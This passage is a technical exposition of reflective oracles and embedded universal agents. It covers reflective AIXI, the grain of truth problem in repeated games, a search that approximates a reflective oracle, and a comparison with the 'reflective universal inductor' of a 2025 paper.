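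Amnesia raises another difficulty because AIXI remembers its whole history. One way to model it is an environment that starts a new agent with the altered memories and passes that agent's rewards back to the original. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, someone falls asleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin has landed tails, she also wakes on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Reflective AIXI would give heads a probability of 1/2 at each awakening, and would accept both of these bets:

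- On Sunday, it wins 15.1 on tails and loses 14.8 on heads.
- At each awakening, it wins 10.1 on heads and loses 9.9 on tails.

The agent gets −14.8 + 10.1 = −4.7 if the coin lands heads and 15.1 − 2 × 9.9 = −4.7 if it lands tails. It loses either way because at each awakening it treats its choice at the other awakening as fixed. An agent that treated the two choices as linked would refuse the second bet, because accepting it loses 4.85 on average.

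### The grain of truth problem

The other agents in an agent's world need not be copies of it. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeatedly play the same game together, form beliefs about one another's strategies, and choose the best response to those beliefs. They proved that if every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others' strategies, play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than some small ε by changing strategy alone.

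The theorem leaves open where such beliefs might come from. A player's best strategy depends on its beliefs, and the other players' beliefs have to allow for that strategy, while their own best strategies depend on those beliefs in turn. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that meets two conditions:

- Whatever strategies the other players choose from the class, a player's beliefs give positive probability to every event that really has positive probability.
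- The player's best response to those beliefs is also in the class.

A small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains only "grim trigger" strategies. Each cooperates until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Once either player has defected, both expect defection from then on, so defecting is the best response. Until then, a player only has to decide when to defect first. Every best response is therefore another grim trigger strategy.

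Leike and colleagues point out that this no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected may now have reason to cooperate again, in case the other is playing tit-for-tat, and no grim trigger strategy does that. Admitting every strategy doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each one positive weight. Admitting all the computable strategies also fails, because a player who learns over them is, like AIXI, too complex to belong to the class it learns over.

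### How a shared oracle solves it

Suppose all the players use the same reflective oracle, and let the class contain every strategy that a machine can compute with it. To each player, the game and the other players form a single environment. If the game is computable, a machine with the oracle can compute this environment. The earlier constructions then give a belief that dominates every strategy in the class, and a best response that is itself in the class.

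In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails. The first player wins a reward of 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Suppose each player knows the other's strategy and chooses by asking the oracle to compare the values of showing heads and showing tails. Let r₁ and r₂ be their probabilities of showing heads.

For the first player, heads is worth r₂ and tails is worth 1 − r₂. The machine that compares them outputs "heads" with probability (r₂ − (1 − r₂) + 1)/2 = r₂. For the second player, the corresponding probability is 1 − r₁. If r₁ were above 1/2, the oracle would always return tails for the second player, so r₂ would be 0. It would then always return tails for the first player too, so r₁ would be 0, contradicting the assumption. If r₁ were below 1/2, the same reasoning would give r₂ = 1 and r₁ = 1, another contradiction. So r₁ must be 1/2. The first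 player randomizes only if r₂ is also 1/2, so both players toss a fair coin, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Wyeth and colleagues prove the general result by giving each player a program that reads the code of the game and of all the players, including its own, and computes a best response. The programs all halt because they query the oracle about one another instead of running one another. Their strategies form an exact Nash equilibrium and are optimal even in situations that never arise.

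### Players who have to learn

Players usually do not know one another's strategies. Wyeth and colleagues first consider repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's actions. Every player starts with the dominant belief ζ about each opponent and always takes the best action given what it has seen. For every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a time after which play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players do not have to explore, know the others' payoffs, or know whether the others are Bayesian.

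Leike and colleagues stated in 2016 that such a result followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues note that the 2016 paper did not prove this or construct the necessary class of strategies, and that it wrongly required players to know that the others were Bayesian.

In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost only about the next round eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability, but they may not do so at first. Wyeth and colleagues point out that in rock, paper, scissors, someone who has often seen an opponent choose rock will naturally choose paper, even though the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random. Players reach equilibrium only after they have learned enough about one another that no exploitable patterns remain.

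Knowing the game is essential here because Bayesian players generally do not learn the value of actions they never take, a limit that *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes for AIXI. Leike and colleagues use this limit to construct two Bayesian players who do not know they are playing matching pennies and play it badly forever. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds out of three, although it could win them all by always showing heads. The second wins one round in three, although it could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads. Each has a dogmatic prior under which any departure from its routine probably leads to a reward of 0 forever, so neither tries anything else.

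Thompson sampling avoids this trap by exploring. The player repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it for long enough to cover all but a small share of the discounted future. That share shrinks over time.

If all players use Thompson sampling over the oracle-computable environments, the probability that any given player is within ε of its best response approaches 1. This holds even if the game is not repeated and the players do not know at the start that other players exist.

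| What the players know | How they choose | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The game and all strategies | Best response | An exact Nash equilibrium, including in situations that never arise |
| The game, but not the strategies | Bayesian best response in a repeated game with visible actions | Play that eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Neither | Thompson sampling | Each player is probably close to its best response at late times |

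The guarantee in the last row does not cover situations the players never reach. Leike and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, because nobody can learn about parts of an unknown game that they never encounter.

### Two impossibility results

Before the oracle, several theorems suggested that the grain of truth problem had no interesting solution. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for repeated games such as matching pennies, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

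- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the others.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of actions.
- **Purity:** for every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one in the class that takes only actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability ε.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

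Roughly, purity lets one replace a random best response with a predictable one. In matching pennies, an opponent who learned to predict the replacement would win every round, so the replacement could not be a best response.

The oracle-based class meets every condition except purity. To show that purity fails, Wyeth and colleagues use a random strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about machine number t and does the opposite of the answer. As with the earlier environment that defeats every deterministic policy, each deterministic strategy in the class has a number, and at the step with that number it takes an action that the random strategy never would.

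Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 argument starts from the observation that a rational player randomizes only when two actions have exactly the same value. If we change each payoff by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution, exact ties have probability 0, so players stop randomizing. In matching pennies, they then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit an opponent they can predict.

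Wyeth and colleagues give two reasons why Foster and Young's result doesn't contradict theirs. The first is that their own class of games is countable, while a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution almost certainly falls outside any given countable set. Both results can therefore be true, but the convergence theorem covers almost none of Foster and Young's altered games.

Second, the oracle can create exact ties. Suppose that matching on heads is worth 1 to the first player and matching on tails is worth 0.9. Its two actions tie if it expects the opponent to play heads with probability 0.9/1.9, or about 0.474. Suppose the machines in its mixture output heads with total probability 0.45, output tails with total probability 0.5, and never halt with the remaining probability of 0.05. The oracle can then set the completed forecast for heads anywhere from 0.45 to 0.5, including exactly 0.9/1.9.

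### One oracle for everybody

All these results assume that the players use the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can resolve the same situation differently. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each gets a reward of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both drivers may keep left under one oracle and right under another. If one driver uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, both expect to pass safely, but they collide.

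In a repeated game, the drivers might learn from their mistakes if each one's strategy were in the other's class. But a strategy that uses one oracle may lie outside the class that another oracle defines, and then the guarantee no longer applies. A shared oracle therefore partly coordinates the players before the game begins. Classical game theory often assumes that players know which equilibrium they are in. Here they don't need to know one another's strategies, but they must agree on how to settle every question of the form "what will you do if you expect me to do this?"

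Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify this assumption for people. They think a reflective oracle is one possible model of how people's reasoning about each other's reasoning comes to an end, since people have roughly equal and limited computing power. More speculatively, they suggest that a shared oracle might suit partly cooperative groups, such as members of one culture or the parts of a single mind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has since offered another solution to the grain of truth problem, built on a "reflective universal inductor". Nobody knows how central reflective oracles are among the possible solutions.

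The assumption is easier to accept for a single agent that predicts itself, because it can use one oracle to model both its own policy and its environment. With several agents, Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of how an agent reasons about others no more intelligent than itself.

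## Approximating a reflective oracle by computation

The agents in the previous sections all call a reflective oracle. The fixed-point theorem proves that such an oracle exists but doesn't show how to find one. In 2016, Leike and colleagues described a program that approximates one. The program never finishes, but its answer to each query converges, so at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues later revised the program to handle any finite set of symbols and to produce the stricter kind of oracle, which has a threshold for every machine and symbol.

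### Testing a partial table

The program lists all queries in a fixed order. Each query consists of a machine T, a history x and a number p, and the oracle must answer it for every symbol T might output. At level k, the program uses a table called a k-partial oracle, which covers only the first k queries. For each of these queries and each symbol, the table gives the probability of answering 1, which must be a multiple of 2^(−k).

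To test a table, the program runs the machines named in those k queries and lets them call the table in place of an oracle, with three restrictions:

- Each machine runs for at most k steps.
- If a machine makes a query that is not in the table, the run ends without an output.
- If the table's entry for a query is v, the machine receives the answer 1 with probability v − 2^(−k) and the answer 0 with probability 1 − v − 2^(−k), or never if the number is negative. Otherwise the run ends without an output.

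Each step can branch in only a few ways, so the program can follow every branch and add up exact output probabilities. The restrictions can only lose probability, so these sums are lower estimates of what the machine would do with a full oracle. The table then has to pass four checks:

- If p is below the lower estimate for a symbol, the entry for that symbol is 1.
- If the lower estimates for the other symbols add up to more than 1 − p, the entry is 0.
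- For a given machine, history and symbol, the entries never increase as p increases, and at most one of them lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- The thresholds implied by the table can add up to 1. For each symbol, take the smallest p with entry 0 (or 1 if there is none). These numbers must sum to at least 1. The largest values of p with entry 1 (or 0 if there is none) must sum to at most 1.

The last check matters even for a machine that never outputs anything. Suppose there are two symbols and the table gives the answer 0 for both at p = 0.3. Then both thresholds would be at most 0.3, so they could not add up to 1. All four checks compare a finite number of fractions, so the program always completes them.

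### Extending tables and backtracking

The program picks a level-1 table that passes, then a level-2 table that passes and extends it, and so on. A table at level k + 1 extends one at level k if no old entry has changed by more than 2^(−k−1). If no extension passes, the program goes back a level and tries another table.

It can discard a failed table for good. From one level to the next, an entry can fall by at most 2^(−k−1), but the amount subtracted in the test falls by 2^(−k−1) too. The machines' chances of receiving each answer therefore never decrease, and neither do the lower estimates. An entry that should be 1 but isn't falls short by at least 2^(−k), while any finite number of later changes add up to less than that. (The 2016 definition subtracts only half as much, which is too little for this argument, although the 2016 proof uses the larger amount.)

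The search never runs out of tables, because rounding any reflective oracle's answers to the first k queries to the nearest multiples of 2^(−k) gives a table that passes every check, and the rounded table for each level extends the one before. Leike and colleagues call their construction a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist, but the proof that the search never gets stuck needs the fixed-point theorem, even though the program can run without it.

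Backtracking at each level also ends, because each level has finitely many tables. With two symbols there are nine at level 1, since each of the two entries can be 0, 1/2 or 1. (Both papers say there are exactly two, but the proof needs only a finite number.) The program abandons a table only after exhausting all its extensions, and never has to return to it. It therefore changes its level-1 table at most eight times. After the last change, it can change its level-2 table only finitely many times, and the same holds at every later level.

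### The liar, level by level

The liar queries whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Suppose its query is first on the list and, to keep the numbers small, its run takes one step. Let v be the table's entry for this query and the symbol 1.

At level 2, the test subtracts 1/4. If v is 0, the liar receives the answer 0 with probability 3/4, so it outputs 1 with probability at least 3/4. The entry should then be 1, so the program rejects the table. If v is 1/4, the liar receives the answer 0 with probability 1/2. The lower estimate of its probability of outputting 1 is then 1/2, which is not above p, so the table passes.

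| Level | Spacing of the grid | Values of v that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/8, 1/2, 5/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 7/16, 1/2, 9/16 |

At level k, only 1/2 and its two neighbours on the grid pass. A search that starts with v = 0 has to move to 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, and converges to 1/2, the answer every reflective oracle must give. From level 2 on, v lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the third check also fixes every other answer about the liar and the symbol 1. For example, when the queries at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 come up on the list, their entries have to be 1 and 0 respectively.

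This search never backtracks, but it would if the liar needed five steps to produce an output. The tests at levels 1 to 4 would then not rule out any value of v, so a program that always tried 0 first could reach level 5 with v = 0. Only 15/32, 16/32 and 17/32 pass at that level, and v can change by at most 1/32. The program would have to go back to level 2, choose 1/4 instead of 0, and then take the largest allowed step each time, through 3/8 and 7/16 to 15/32.

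### Why the limit is reflective

Once the program has settled on a table at level k, the table's entries can change by at most 2^(−k) in total, so they converge. Let O be the oracle that answers with the limiting probabilities.

The lower estimates rise towards the machines' true output probabilities under O. They never exceed those probabilities, because the tests never give any answer more probability than O does. They get arbitrarily close, because the effects of the time limit, the missing queries and the subtracted 2^(−k) shrink to zero as k grows. So if a machine outputs a symbol with probability above p, the lower estimate eventually exceeds p, and from then on every table answers 1. The argument for the answer 0 is the same.

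For each machine, history and symbol, every rational p except at most one ends up with the answer 1 or 0. Every p with answer 1 is below every p with answer 0, so the two groups meet at a single threshold. The fourth check ensures that the thresholds for the different symbols sum to exactly 1. These are the conditions that define a reflective oracle.

### Why this oracle cannot decide halting

Leike and colleagues' proof that reflective oracles are not halting oracles uses a liar machine, which computes the oracle's answer about the machine's own output to within 1/3 and then does the opposite. If the liar could decide halting, it could get this estimate from the search. At each stage, it would take a program that continues the search until the answer moves more than 1/3 from its current value, and decide whether that program halts. Because the answers converge, at some stage the program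 does not halt, and the current answer is then within 1/3 of the limit.

The argument shows that no single limit-computable reflective oracle can be used to decide halting. The oracle that assigns all the missing probability of ordinary programs to the symbol 0 reveals whether they halt, so it cannot be limit-computable. No reflective oracle is estimable either, because the liar could then compute the estimate without deciding halting.

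### Where the hypothesis class lies

The class of oracle-computable distributions contains every estimable measure, whatever the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues use the construction to add an upper limit on the class, showing that if the oracle is limit-computable, so are the forecasts of every distribution in it.

The predictor ξ shows that both inclusions are strict. It dominates every estimable measure, and Hutter proved that no estimable semimeasure does that, so ξ, which is in the class, is not estimable. With a limit-computable oracle, ξ is limit-computable. Hutter also proved that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures, so ξ fails to dominate some of them, and those are outside the class. Which limit-computable measures are in the class depends on the oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the estimable measures is in it for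 every reflective oracle.

The agent's policy is also in the class, so its action probabilities are limit-computable. The table compares this result with the upper bounds that Leike and Hutter proved for agents with discounted rewards and infinite lifetimes.

| Agent | Exactly optimal actions | Actions within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that knows its computable environment | Limit-computable | Computable |
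| AIXI, counting all expected rewards | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, counting only futures that never end | Limit-computable with an oracle one level higher | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| An agent with a limit-computable reflective oracle | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |

The two versions of AIXI differ because its hypotheses include environments that may stop. For example, one action might give a reward of 1 and end the environment, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The original definition for infinite lifetimes counts only endless futures, so an agent following it chooses the 0.01. This definition is harder to compute because looking further ahead can lower an action's estimated value as well as raise it. The two definitions agree on environments that a reflective oracle has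 completed, because those never stop. The other difference between the rows comes from exact ties, which the oracle settles at random.

Some of the bounds on AIXI's computability are not known to be tight. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machines, the version of AIXI that counts only endless futures is not limit-computable. For the version that counts all rewards, they prove that exact optimality is not computable, which leaves open whether it is limit-computable.

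### What an anytime algorithm provides

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approach an ideal that is harder to compute, so that ideal would be useless as a guide to practice. They call a program that approaches a limit-computable function an anytime algorithm, because one can stop it at any time and take its current answer.

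But that answer comes with no sign of how accurate it is. The search might give the same answer to a query for a million levels and then backtrack and replace it. If a program could compute a stage by which the search was accurate, one could run the search to that stage and read off the answer, so the oracle would be estimable. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves the general principle for yes-or-no questions. If one can compute a bound on when the answers stop changing, the final answer is computable.

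This is the sense in which Wyeth and colleagues' solution can be, as they write, "computationally approximated arbitrarily closely". An agent using the approximation would not necessarily behave well, because the answers converge separately for each history and every step brings a new history. An agent that ran the search for a thousand levels before each action might use answers that had not yet converged every time, and the convergence theorems about the limiting policy would not apply to it.

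The construction does not give a useful running time either. With two symbols, there are 625 tables at level 2, 531,441 at level 3, and more than 10^60 at level 10, which still covers only ten queries.

### The objection from limited computation

An agent that is part of its world has limited time and memory, and much of what it does is a response to those limits. It writes down intermediate results, uses a calculator, and decides which problems deserve more thought. Wyeth concedes that an agent with AIXI's computing power has no reason to do any of this, and credits the point to Abram Demski, who calls it the scratchpad problem. Wyeth tried to get around it by having an AIXI-like agent send a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner, but decided that AIXI was too powerful for this to be interesting. Self-improvement raises the same difficulty, because an agent that already gets every forecast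 it needs from an oracle gains nothing by rewriting its code to run faster.

A reflective oracle also makes it too easy to predict others. Suppose a chess program is sure to choose a move eventually but needs a million years. An agent can still find the probability of any given move to within 1/1000 by querying the oracle ten times. Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, objects in the discussion under the forum post *World-models containing self-models* that an agent with such an oracle can simply see a smarter agent's distribution over actions. A theory of limited agents would have to explain how a weak reasoner can say anything useful about a strong one.

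Predicting an equal is no easier for an agent with limited computation, because each of its hypotheses uses much less computation than the agent itself. Taylor considers an agent that runs every hypothesis of up to l bits for time t, which takes about 2^l · t. A hypothesis about this agent would have only time t to predict the result. If l is 20 and t is one second, it would have one second to predict a computation that takes about twelve days. Assuming access to a reflective oracle removes this difficulty.

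Wyeth replies that some problems of embedded agency do not come from limited computation. Radiation that flips bits in a robot's memory interferes with its actions however fast it computes, and an agent that plays against its copy has to decide whether to treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, even with unlimited computation. Studying agents with unlimited computation isolates these problems. It is also more modest than seeking a full theory of limited agents, which would have to describe something like the best possible program for a given machine and so would come close to solving AI in practice.

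This defence seems right for those particular questions, but it assumes that the idea of an unlimited agent inside a world makes sense. Wyeth worries about ending up with a "theory of nothing", since any agent inside a world with limited computation is limited too. One could study what happens as both the agent and its world gain computing power, but the result might depend on which gains it faster.

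### Bounded versions

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, another forum post, describes a kind of oracle that it says is explicitly computable. These oracles answer correctly only about machines that run for a sufficiently short time with the same oracle, so they don't have to determine whether a machine will ever produce an output. The post suggests that they could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, Hutter's variant of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, but does not construct one.

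*Bounded Oracle Induction* uses a bounded reflective oracle to rebuild logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The two ideas are mathematically close because logical induction relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a special case of the theorem behind reflective oracles.

Kusum's 2026 work still assumes the full oracle. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead starts from the work that computation takes, including reading observations, choosing what to compute, storing results and updating beliefs. It measures difficulty by the length of the shortest extra input that would let an agent reach a required level of performance, given its current state and a fixed limit on work. A stored result can shorten this input, so scratch work has a definite value. If the agent could do unlimited work, storing the result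 would have no value because the agent could always recompute it.

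## Using the predictor itself as the oracle

A reflective oracle answers questions about any machine, and an agent has to build its predictor from the answers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published by Google researchers in November 2025, proposes an oracle that answers questions only about the predictor. The hypotheses are programs that generate whole universes, including the agent, and these programs can query the predictor's forecasts as they run.

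### Universes as programs

A "universe" in the paper is a joint distribution over histories. The program that generates it takes no input and writes a string of bits, which a fixed code translates into alternating actions and percepts. The string is endless unless the program stalls.

Let λ(h) be the probability that a program's output starts with h. The predictor ρ is the weighted average of these probabilities over all programs, with prior weights such as 2^(−K):

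ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) · λ(h), and ρ(b | h) = ρ(hb)/ρ(h).

A query consists of a bit b, a history h and a rational number p. The oracle always answers 1 if ρ(b | h) is above p, and always answers 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. The paper calls an oracle that meets these conditions a reflective universal inductor oracle ("inductor oracle" from here on), and calls ρ a reflective universal inductor. As with a reflective oracle, the definition is circular, because ρ averages over programs that call the oracle, and the oracle's answers must be correct about ρ.

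### Why programs may make only so many queries

Before writing each bit, a program must compute a number N without using the oracle, and it can then make at most N queries. N can be any size, and the program can do any amount of ordinary computation.

Without this limit, there might be no consistent oracle. Suppose a program with weight 0.6 keeps asking the oracle whether ρ gives a first bit of 1 a probability above 1/2, and writes 1 as soon as the oracle answers 0. A second program, with weight 0.4, never writes anything. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1. No value of r is consistent. If r is below 1, the first program is certain to write 1 eventually, so ρ(1) is 0.6 and r should be 1. If r is 1, the first program runs forever without writing anything, so ρ(1) is 0 and r should be 0.

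If the program can make only ten queries, it writes 1 with probability 1 − r¹⁰, which changes continuously with r. The answers are then consistent when 0.6 × (1 − r¹⁰) = 0.5, so r is about 0.84.

A reflective oracle needs no such limit because it can assign the missing probability to the output 1, whereas an inductor oracle has to report the true probability.

### Why an inductor oracle exists

The paper proves that an inductor oracle exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior, again using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. A candidate oracle is a table that lists, for each query, the probability of answering 1. Each table determines what ρ would be if programs received answers from it, and the map F sends the table to the set of all tables that would be correct about that ρ. Each entry in these tables must be 0, must be 1, or can be any probability, so the theorem's other conditions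 hold as before. The remaining condition is that the graph of F is closed, which follows if each forecast ρ(b | h) changes continuously with the table.

The continuity follows in four steps:

1. Once we fix the answers to a program's N queries, only its coin flips are random. The probability that it writes its next bit after step d therefore goes to 0 as d grows. There are at most 2^N patterns of answers, so late outputs have little probability whatever the table is. (N may itself depend on coin flips, but very large values are rare.)
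2. The probability of writing a given bit within d steps is a polynomial in the answer probabilities, so it is continuous. Since late outputs hardly matter, the total probability is continuous too. Repeating the argument bit by bit extends this to whole strings.
3. The prior weights have a finite sum, so the average ρ(h) is also continuous.
4. Some program simply prints h, so ρ(h) never falls below that program's weight. Dividing by ρ(h) is therefore safe, and ρ(b | h) is continuous.

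Wyeth and colleagues' proof for reflective oracles does not need the first step, because they never determine what the machines actually output.

The paper leaves open whether each prior has only one inductor. Small classes can have several inductors. For example, if half the weight is on a version of the echo whose query is about ρ and half is on a fair coin, r can again be 0, 1/2 or 1.

### How the grain of truth follows

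Because ρ is a mixture over the class, it dominates every universe in the class. An agent that uses ρ to predict its own life needs its universe to be in the class, so it has to stay within the query limit.

The agent can do this by looking a finite number of steps ahead. With two actions and two percepts, forecasting every percept over the next three steps takes 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 forecasts. Binary search finds each one to within 1/1000 in ten queries (assuming one bit per percept), so the agent needs 840 queries, a number it can compute in advance. The paper proves the general result for agents that look kₜ steps ahead at step t and choose an action within εₜ of the best, with both sequences computable. If the environment also stays within the limit, one program can alternate between running the agent and running the environment, and that program is among ρ's hypotheses. The environment may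 contain other agents of the same kind.

This route is shorter than the one through machine Q, which computes the mixture using an oracle that answers questions about single machines. But these agents cannot plan over an infinite future, because that may take infinitely many queries. They also cannot ask the oracle to compare two actions, because it answers questions only about ρ.

### The two oracles compared

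| | Reflective oracle | Inductor oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What a query can be about | The next output of any machine | The next bit according to ρ |
| Missing probability | The oracle assigns it to possible outputs | It stays missing |
| Hypothesis class | The completions of all machines | All programs that limit their queries, including those that stall |
| Priors | Agents can have different priors | All agents share one prior |
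| Computability | Some reflective oracles are limit-computable | The existence proof gives no upper bound |

A program that contradicts the predictor shows the effect of missing probability. It queries whether the predictor gives a first bit of 1 a probability above 1/2, then writes 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Suppose this program has weight 0.5, a program that writes 1 has weight 0.3, and a program that never writes anything has weight 0.2.

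With an inductor oracle, the silent program contributes nothing. If r is the probability that the oracle answers 1, then ρ(1) = 0.5(1 − r) + 0.3 = 0.8 − 0.5r. Always answering 1 would make ρ(1) 0.3, and always answering 0 would make it 0.8, so both would be wrong. The forecast must therefore be 0.5, which means r = 0.6 and the contrarian writes 1 with probability 0.4.

With a reflective oracle, the predictor averages over completed programs, and the oracle can complete the silent program in any way. If the oracle assigns probability q to the output 1, the forecast is 0.8 + 0.2q − 0.5r, which equals 0.5 when r = 0.6 + 0.4q. The contrarian then writes 1 with probability 0.4 − 0.4q, which ranges from 0 to 0.4 depending on how the oracle completes the silent program, even though the two programs are unrelated.

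The silent program can also keep its influence. If q and the first bit are both 0, the silent program holds 40% of the weight at the next step. With an inductor oracle, it loses all its weight as soon as any bit appears. According to the paper, this is a conceptual advantage of the inductor but matters little for prediction, because ξ's error bound holds in any universe that never stalls, however the oracle completes the other programs.

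The classes also differ less than they appear to. The programs behind ρ generate every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The reflective-oracle class cannot literally include all of these, although the paper says it does, because completed distributions always sum to one and some semimeasures don't. But if machine Q used Solomonoff's M in place of its own mixture, its completion would dominate M, and therefore every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

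More is known about the computability of reflective oracles than of inductor oracles. Leike gives a limit-computable reflective oracle, but the search that finds it does not carry over directly to inductor oracles. That search rejects a wrong answer of 1 when the probabilities of the other symbols grow too large. An inductor oracle's answer of 1 can also be wrong because the probability is missing altogether, and running a program for longer never proves that it has stalled for good. The paper's programme is to add only as much incomputability as the agents require, so this leaves a gap in it.

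### Two groups with the same idea

The paper also builds agents on an ordinary reflective oracle. The predictor for these agents has the same guarantee as machine Q's completion, but is built from a chain of machines, each correct for histories one bit longer than the last. These agents can plan over an infinite future, and if their environment is oracle-computable, the universe that contains them is too.

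This part of the paper overlaps with Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI. In a public exchange after the paper appeared, Wyeth said that the two groups had independently arrived at a joint distribution with a grain of truth. One of the Google researchers agreed and said the team had done most of its work before the 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues came out. Wyeth called the differences "pretty technical" and placed the inductor halfway between reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction and logical induction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead presents the inductor as closer in spirit to Solomonoff's original method, and leaves combining the strengths of the two oracles to future work.

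### Cooperation between similar agents

The paper's agents treat their own actions as evidence, so they can cooperate with copies of themselves. To describe how such agents eventually behave, the paper defines a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own joint predictor and the predictor is right about what happens. In the approximate version, the predictions may be off by ε.

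The main theorem covers repeated games in which the players know their own rewards and see everyone's actions. Each player's predictor must dominate the true universe and give every finite history positive probability. Then for every ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players are in an ε-approximate equilibrium of this kind.

The equilibrium can be cooperative. In the paper's example, two identical agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies.

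If the other player is a copy, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting. If it is independent, defecting earns 1 more. The agents therefore cooperate once the copy hypothesis has more than half the weight. Let mₖ be the prior probability that a policy defects for k rounds against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has weight

α / (α + (1 − α) · mₖ),

because only the independent hypothesis has to treat the other player's k defections as a coincidence. Suppose that 5% of the prior is on policies that always defect, and that half of the rest drop out each round. If α is 0.1, the weight is about 0.40 after three rounds and 0.504 after four, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If α is below about 0.048, they defect forever.

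The result depends heavily on α. The paper argues for a large value because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. It also proves that a Solomonoff prior always links agents to their environments in this way, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong. For example, a policy and an environment that share most of their code might take 1,000 bits each to describe separately but only 1,010 bits to describe together. The bound on a joint predictor's loss is then 1,010 bits, compared with 2,000 bits in total for separate predictors.

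The paper warns that these bounds can be loose, so the gain in actual predictions may be much smaller. With a reflective oracle, Wyeth's result on mutual dominance limits the gain to a constant, however much code the policy and environment share. A separate model of the environment can include a hypothesis that infers the shared code from the agent's past actions.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own action as evidence. Ortega, in *Universal AI as Imitation* (2026), also uses a universal mixture over whole histories, but has the agent update its beliefs only on the world's responses and treat its actions as interventions from outside. An agent following that rule would consider its copy equally likely to cooperate whichever action the agent itself took. The Google paper objects that nothing intervenes from outside when the agent is part of the universe, so the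 rule discards information.

### Beliefs about actions nobody takes

An agent in the cooperative equilibrium never defects, so its forecast of what would follow a defection is never tested. If its predictor gives defection probability 0, the forecast is undefined. The paper defines it by taking a limit of predictors that give every history positive probability. Suppose these predictors give mutual cooperation probability 1 − δ and mutual defection probability δ. As δ goes to 0, so does the probability that the agent defects, but the probability that the other player defects if the agent does stays at 1. The agent therefore expects a payoff of 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating.

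A stricter concept, the *embedded equilibrium*, requires all players to use the same distribution for what would follow untried actions. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if that distribution links the players' choices, but not if it treats them as independent, because defecting against a cooperator is then worth 3. The paper proves that play in repeated games converges to approximate embedded equilibria when all players have the same predictor.

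The guarantees are weaker when agents do not know their rewards or cannot see everything. They still converge to a version of the subjective equilibrium that allows for their private but correlated histories. But any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. Each agent only has to believe that departing from its policy would be disastrous. Treating actions as evidence could make this problem worse, because an agent may take its own departure from the policy as a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

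Agents that plan a fixed number of steps, k, and predict their own actions after that face a further difficulty. Self-AIXI is the case k = 1. For every k, the paper constructs a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never approaches the best response to its own beliefs, even though the grain of truth holds. If the chosen universal machine counts as reasonable, this refutes the conjecture by Catt and colleagues that Self-AIXI's off-policy condition fails only in exotic cases. According to the paper, Wyeth pointed out the failure at about the same time, but without a rigorous proof.

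Agents that plan further and further ahead avoid this failure. Suppose the agent on the island must choose to swim five times in a row to reach the other side. With k = 2, it plans the jump and the first stroke but predicts the other four. If it predicts only a 0.3 chance of finishing, it stays. Once k reaches 6, it plans the whole crossing and jumps. The paper proves that if k grows without limit and the errors in the agents' choices shrink to 0, the agents converge to an approximate subjective equilibrium without any off-policy condition.

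But planning more of its actions makes an agent ignore more of what it has learned about itself. Even with a horizon of two steps, the robot in the radioactive room repeats AIXI's mistake, because it plans both entering and cleaning.
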